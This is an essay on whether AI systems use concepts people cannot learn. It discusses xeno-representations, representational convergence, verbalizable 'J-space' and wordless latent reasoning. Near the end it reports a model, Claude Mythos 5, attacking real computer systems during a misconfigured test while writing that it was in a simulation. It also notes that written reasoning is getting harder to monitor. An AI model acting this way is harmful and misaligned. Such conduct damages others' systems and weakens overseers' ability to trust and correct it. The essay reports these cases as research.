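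The chess study comes closest to testing that, since the grandmasters had to learn ideas that nobody could put neatly into words. A stronger test would use concepts that several different kinds of network learn quickly from examples, and would give people as much time and as many teaching methods as they wanted. Slow progress would suggest that people can get past the limit with enough time and teaching. If they made no progress under any method, that would begin to suggest that the limit is fixed, as it is for the dog.

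The failed lesson falls far short of this standard. The grandmaster had limited time to study four worked examples of the concept, and few students would learn calculus that way.

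## Whether AI systems use concepts people cannot acquire

The AlphaZero study gave the grandmasters only concepts that another network had already learned from examples. But interpretability researchers, who explain an AI system's behaviour by examining its internal workings, have to explain whatever concepts the system uses, and people may be unable to learn some of them.

Researchers who study neural networks have a great advantage over those who study brains. They know every number in a network, and they can change any of them and run the network again. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare this to a physicist who could see and move every particle in the universe. But a network's methods emerge during training and nobody designs them, so a researcher can know all the numbers and still have no idea how the network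 reaches its answers.

### Alien concepts and explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the set of concepts a machine can use with the set a person can use. Concepts in both sets pose no problem. People could learn some of the machine's other concepts with effort and a good explanation. The rest are alien concepts, which matter to the machine's computation but cannot be translated into anything a human can understand. If a system depended heavily on alien concepts, interpretability researchers could not explain it, however good their tools were.

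Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "Principle of Explanatory Optimism" for the hope that AI systems will not use concepts people cannot acquire. In its strong form, the principle is that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence of a certain class, and in its weak form, that they can understand most of it. In both forms, people may use memory devices, tools and as much time as they need. The principle closely resembles Deutsch's claim that people are universal explainers.

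Ayonrinde and Jaburi say they offer no arguments for either form, and they invite others to define the principle properly and then prove or refute it. Defining it may be the harder task, because the principle applies to minds within some "explanatory complexity class" and they leave open what such a class would be. Until somebody settles this, an optimist could dismiss any counterexample by saying that the machine belongs to a higher class.

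The weak form also needs a way to measure "most". One proposed measure is the share of the variation in a network's behaviour that people can explain. But even a small unexplained share may matter a great deal. For example, someone could explain 99 per cent of a chess program's moves but not the ones that beat grandmasters.

### Xeno-representations

Pierucci and colleagues propose a way to search language models for concepts that people cannot acquire. They use the term "xeno-representation" for a distinction that a model represents and uses but that has no adequate human counterpart. Their counting argument shows only that a network has room for such distinctions, so they turn to experiments.

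They separate locating a representation from saying what it means. In 2024, for example, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction in the activity of language models that was connected with refusing requests. When they removed it, the models refused much less often, and when they added it, the models refused more. Arditi's team could both locate the representation and say what it meant. With a xeno-representation, researchers could only locate it. Pierucci and colleagues suggest three tests for a candidate:

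1. Researchers can find the same internal structure reliably across a defined range of contexts.
2. Changing the structure changes what the model computes or does, in a way that random changes of the same size do not.
3. Attempts to say what the structure means give weak or inconsistent results, although the structure itself is stable.

The third test cannot distinguish a concept that nobody could understand from one that nobody has decoded yet. Some models, for instance, represent the days of the week as points evenly spaced around a circle. Adding four days to Friday means moving four-sevenths of the way around the circle, past Monday to Tuesday. Someone who found the circle before thinking of weekdays might have struggled to name the concept, even though it is a familiar one.

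Pierucci and colleagues end their paper with a catalogue of possible xeno-representations, with names such as "echoid" and "mycelioid". They say these examples are hypothetical, and they report no actual xeno-representations. Several of the examples would not be alien even if they existed. An echoid, for example, would make distant words in a text more likely to share a letter, and they say people could describe this completely.

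A better example is a single feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a piece of music that seems about to end and doesn't, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late step that changes the result of a program. All four involve an expectation that turns out to be wrong. Pierucci and colleagues suppose that the model might be tracking something more exact, for which people have no concept. But someone who saw enough cases might learn that concept, as the grandmasters learned ideas that nobody could name.

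Pierucci and colleagues also ask what lies halfway between love and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A model represents both as lists of numbers, so their average is easy to calculate. If love were (2, 6) and the theorem (4, 0), the halfway point would be (3, 3). They accept that this point is of interest only if the model uses it, and they do not show that any model does.

It is also unclear how strong their claim is meant to be. They define a xeno-representation as one for which humans lack an adequate concept, but people can acquire new concepts. In their conclusion, they say they do not mean to declare these representations permanently unknowable, and they hope researchers will eventually understand some of them. A xeno-representation may therefore be only a concept that people have not learned yet.

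### What researchers find when they search with human labels

Pierucci and colleagues ask why researchers keep finding familiar distinctions in neural networks, such as sentiment, location and grammatical number, when a network could represent an enormous range of them. Their question resembles one the physicist Enrico Fermi is supposed to have asked, which was why nobody had seen any aliens in such a vast universe.

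Some argue that researchers mostly search AI systems for familiar concepts. One common tool is a probe, a small program that learns to read a property from a network's activity. Researchers train it on examples they have already labelled with that property. Another method compares parts of a vision network with a fixed list of objects, materials and colours. A third starts with a description of a personality trait in ordinary English.

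Other methods don't use labels. A sparse autoencoder breaks a network's activity into a large number of features, only a few of which are active at once. But researchers often judge the result by whether people can name the features. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the method relies on the theory that networks store each concept as a direction, with only a few active at a time. If a network stored a concept another way, a sparse autoencoder might find only pieces of it.

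So we can infer little from how few unfamiliar concepts researchers have found. But a feature that nobody can name is not evidence of an alien concept either, because it may be a fragment or a product of the method. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments by Menon and others in which sparse autoencoder features matched recognisable properties of the input but had little effect on what the network computed.

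### Learning from human text

There are good reasons to expect human and machine concepts to overlap. Language models learn mainly from things people have written, and companies then train them further on human instructions and preferences. Representing the distinctions people make helps a model predict what they will write next. Pierucci and colleagues agree that the overlap should be large.

Human text also contains patterns that its writers never noticed. In the 1960s, two statisticians used the frequency of ordinary words such as "upon" to work out who wrote the disputed *Federalist Papers*. A language model may pick up many patterns like this, but most people can understand this one as soon as someone explains it.

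The argument is weaker for systems that learn from something other than text. Pierucci and colleagues mention electronic noses, which detect smells with an array of gas sensors. A network trained on their signals might distinguish smells that people cannot. But as with ultraviolet light, people can understand a difference they cannot perceive, and a chemist could find out which molecules cause it.

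Training AI systems to cooperate may also lead them away from human language. Pierucci and colleagues describe an experiment in which programs began by communicating in a human language and were then rewarded only for succeeding at a task. Their messages remained useful to them but drifted from ordinary usage. In another experiment, programs that invented their own code achieved nearly perfect results, but people found the code hard to interpret. Such messages may be no more mysterious than another person's shorthand, but they show that AI systems can depart from human language when nothing rewards them for keeping to it.

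### Whether networks converge on one picture of the world

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general reason to expect that different minds will represent the world in similar ways. It argues that neural networks converge on a single statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if some learn from pictures and others from text. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things. Pictures and sentences are like different shadows of the same world. Each task a network performs rules out some ways of representing that world, so networks that perform many tasks have fewer ways to differ.

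To test this, they compared vision models with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they listed the 10 other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly. They did the same for its caption with the language model, then counted how many picture-caption pairs appeared in both lists. With 1,024 pairs, the lists from two unrelated models would overlap by about 1 per cent. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its lists overlapped with those of the vision models.

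Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, accept this result but challenge the larger claim. Measures that compare the whole pattern of similarities among the items, rather than only the nearest neighbours, can give higher scores for larger networks even if the networks have nothing in common. This is partly because larger networks describe each item with more numbers, which allows more chance resemblances. Larger networks also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match between any two layers. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances of a good match, and two 48-layer networks give 2,304.

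To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and measured the similarity again. They repeated this many times to find a threshold τ that chance alone exceeds only about one time in 20. If the real score is s, and the highest possible score is 1, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if s is below τ. A score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.2, and the same score with a threshold of 0.4 becomes zero.

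Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of models. For one standard measure of the whole pattern, the correlation between the two models' similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure based on nearest neighbours, it stayed at about 0.85. They conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which things they place close together, but that there is little evidence that their overall arrangements are becoming more alike. They name this more modest claim after Plato's student Aristotle.

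Other researchers disagree about the overall arrangement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that networks also have similar skeletons, meaning the shortest possible links that connect all the items, though their exact distances match less well. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that about 88 per cent of the links two networks shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the skeleton adds little new evidence.

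Shi and colleagues also criticise the correction, which they say can remove the trend when researchers pick the best match among many layers. When they compared fixed layers, the corrected similarity still tended to rise with the size of the language model. They therefore regard the question as open. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that some of the agreement may come from accidental correlations rather than a shared picture of reality. Shuffling the captions helps to rule this out, since it shows how much agreement would arise by chance.

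Even if networks converged completely on the same representations, this would not show that people can understand them. Newton and Leibniz developed calculus independently, but that does not mean dogs can understand it. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two models could arrive at the same distinction even if it had no human counterpart. A representation that occurs in only one network could still be easy to explain.

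Similarity between AI networks and human brains is more relevant, and Huh and colleagues cite studies that found it. They suggest that brains and networks are alike because they face similar tasks, such as recognising objects. But people already perform these tasks well, so the studies provide little evidence about concepts that people might lack.

The comparison of pictures and captions has a similar limitation, because it uses only pictures that people have been able to describe. Two systems can also agree about which items are neighbours without sharing a concept. For example, a child who thinks whales are fish may agree with a zoologist that a picture of a whale belongs near a picture of a shark.

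### What a language model can put into words

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers, which a series of layers modifies until the model can predict the next word. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for patterns in the middle layers that the model could put into words. For each word in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in a layer's activity would affect the chance of the model producing that word, then or later, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts. This calculation, which uses a table of derivatives called a Jacobian, gives a direction for each word. They use the term "J-space" for the patterns that combine a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

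They tested mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic. When they asked it to think of a sport, the direction for "soccer" was strongly active before the model answered "Soccer". When they swapped in the direction for "rugby", it answered "Rugby". In another test, they told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting. The model wrote only the sentence, but "nine" appeared in the J-space in the middle layers and "seven" appeared in later layers.

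The J-space never accounted for more than a tenth of the variation in the model's activity. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of each concept into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. The inside part typically made up 6 or 7 per cent of the variation. Exchanging the inside parts of two concepts put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, while exchanging the outside parts by the same amount did so in 5 per cent. This is a reason not to judge a part's importance by its share of the variation, since an explanation of nine-tenths of the activity could leave out the part that determines what the model reports.

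Some of the activity outside the J-space is quite ordinary, even though it might seem the obvious place to look for alien concepts. In one test, a passage broke off where it needed an adjective. The model supplied one, but the word "adjective" appeared in the J-space only when researchers asked what part of speech would come next. Most people also use adjectives correctly without thinking of the word "adjective", and linguists can still explain what they are doing.

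The J-space consists of the patterns of activity inside Claude that the model could express in words. Anthropic reports that when researchers stopped Claude from using it, the model still interacted normally but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". Apparently, the rest of the activity is enough for fluent speech, correct grammar and simple facts, while harder reasoning depends on the J-space. This is modest evidence against the idea that a model does its most difficult thinking in concepts people cannot acquire.

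The evidence is only modest because Gurnee and colleagues looked for directions that correspond to words. Their method would probably miss a concept that no word fits, or show it as a list of loosely related words. They acknowledge that the basic method misses even familiar concepts if the model's vocabulary has no single entry for them. A direction that makes the model more likely to say "nine" could also carry information beyond the human concept of nine.

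### Reasoning without words

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Shibo Hao and colleagues trained a model to reason without writing out the steps. A model normally chooses one word at each step, and that word becomes part of its next input. A choice among 50,000 words carries at most about 16 bits. Hao and his colleagues instead fed the activity of the last layer, a list of 768 numbers, straight back into the model. During training, they gradually replaced the written reasoning steps with wordless ones.

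The model solved 97 per cent of logic puzzles that required planning ahead, compared with about 78 per cent for a model that wrote out its steps. It did worse than that model on school mathematics problems, solving 34 per cent compared with 43 per cent.

Hao and his colleagues could also explain much of what the wordless steps did in the logic puzzles. Suppose A leads to B and C, and only one of them leads to the answer. A model reasoning in written steps has to follow one first and may have to come back for the other. A wordless step can represent both at once, and the next step can represent everything that B and C lead to. This method is called breadth-first search, and programmers learn it as students. In 2025, the paper *Reasoning by Superposition* proved that a small network could use such steps to search a web of one-way links.

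Also in 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a larger model that can repeat some of its layers many times before it produces each word, so it can do more work on a problem without writing anything. They suggested that such models could capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words. They may, but people also understand diagrams and chess positions that are hard to describe.

Wordless reasoning makes it harder to find out which concepts a model uses. Even written reasoning is becoming less helpful. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the written reasoning of its model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor. Written reasoning can also be misleading. Pierucci and colleagues describe Anthropic's investigation of its model Claude Mythos 5, which attacked real computer systems during a badly configured test. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence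 that it was not. Anthropic later warned against inferring what the model believed from its written reasoning alone. Pierucci and colleagues say that the case is not evidence of a xeno-representation, and people can certainly understand the thought "this is a simulation".

### How to tell an alien concept from an undecoded one

If a feature passed all three of Pierucci and colleagues' tests and nobody could say what it meant, researchers would still have to rule out more ordinary explanations before treating it as a concept people cannot acquire. The feature might combine several familiar concepts, in which case dividing up the network's activity differently should produce parts that people can name. It might instead be a long list of unrelated cases that the network has memorised, in which case other kinds of network could not learn it from a few examples.

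The next step would be to give people the long course of teaching that the grandmasters never had, and to include other unnamed features that are equally hard for networks. If people learned those features but not this one, poor teaching would be a less likely explanation for the failure.

Researchers would also have to decide what counts as learning the feature. Someone with a device that lit up whenever the feature was active could sort examples perfectly without understanding it. But people might learn how the feature relates to other features, what activates it, and what follows when it changes. Physicists learned about quantum amplitudes in much this way, from the rules for adding them rather than from everyday experience. If people could use such relations to predict what the model would do in new cases, and understand why, they would have acquired the concept.

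Pierucci and colleagues recommend that researchers map a representation's relations and effects in detail, even if they cannot translate it. It is difficult to establish that a concept is alien this way, because the more people can explain with such a map, the less reason there is to call the representation alien. It would remain a good candidate only if people could read the map and operate the device, but still could not see why the cases belonged together or work out a new case for themselves.

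Someone might still invent a better lesson. Someone might also invent a way to teach dogs calculus, but we can be much more confident that dogs cannot learn it, because we know what calculus requires and have good evidence that dogs lack it. Researchers would need a similar explanation of why people fail to learn a concept. They might propose, for example, that the concept requires a mind to relate six variables at once, and that no chunking or notation can break it into smaller parts. They could then predict that people would learn similar concepts with three or four variables and fail at others with six. If people failed in exactly those cases, even after years of practice with paper and software, that would be strong evidence that people cannot acquire the concept.
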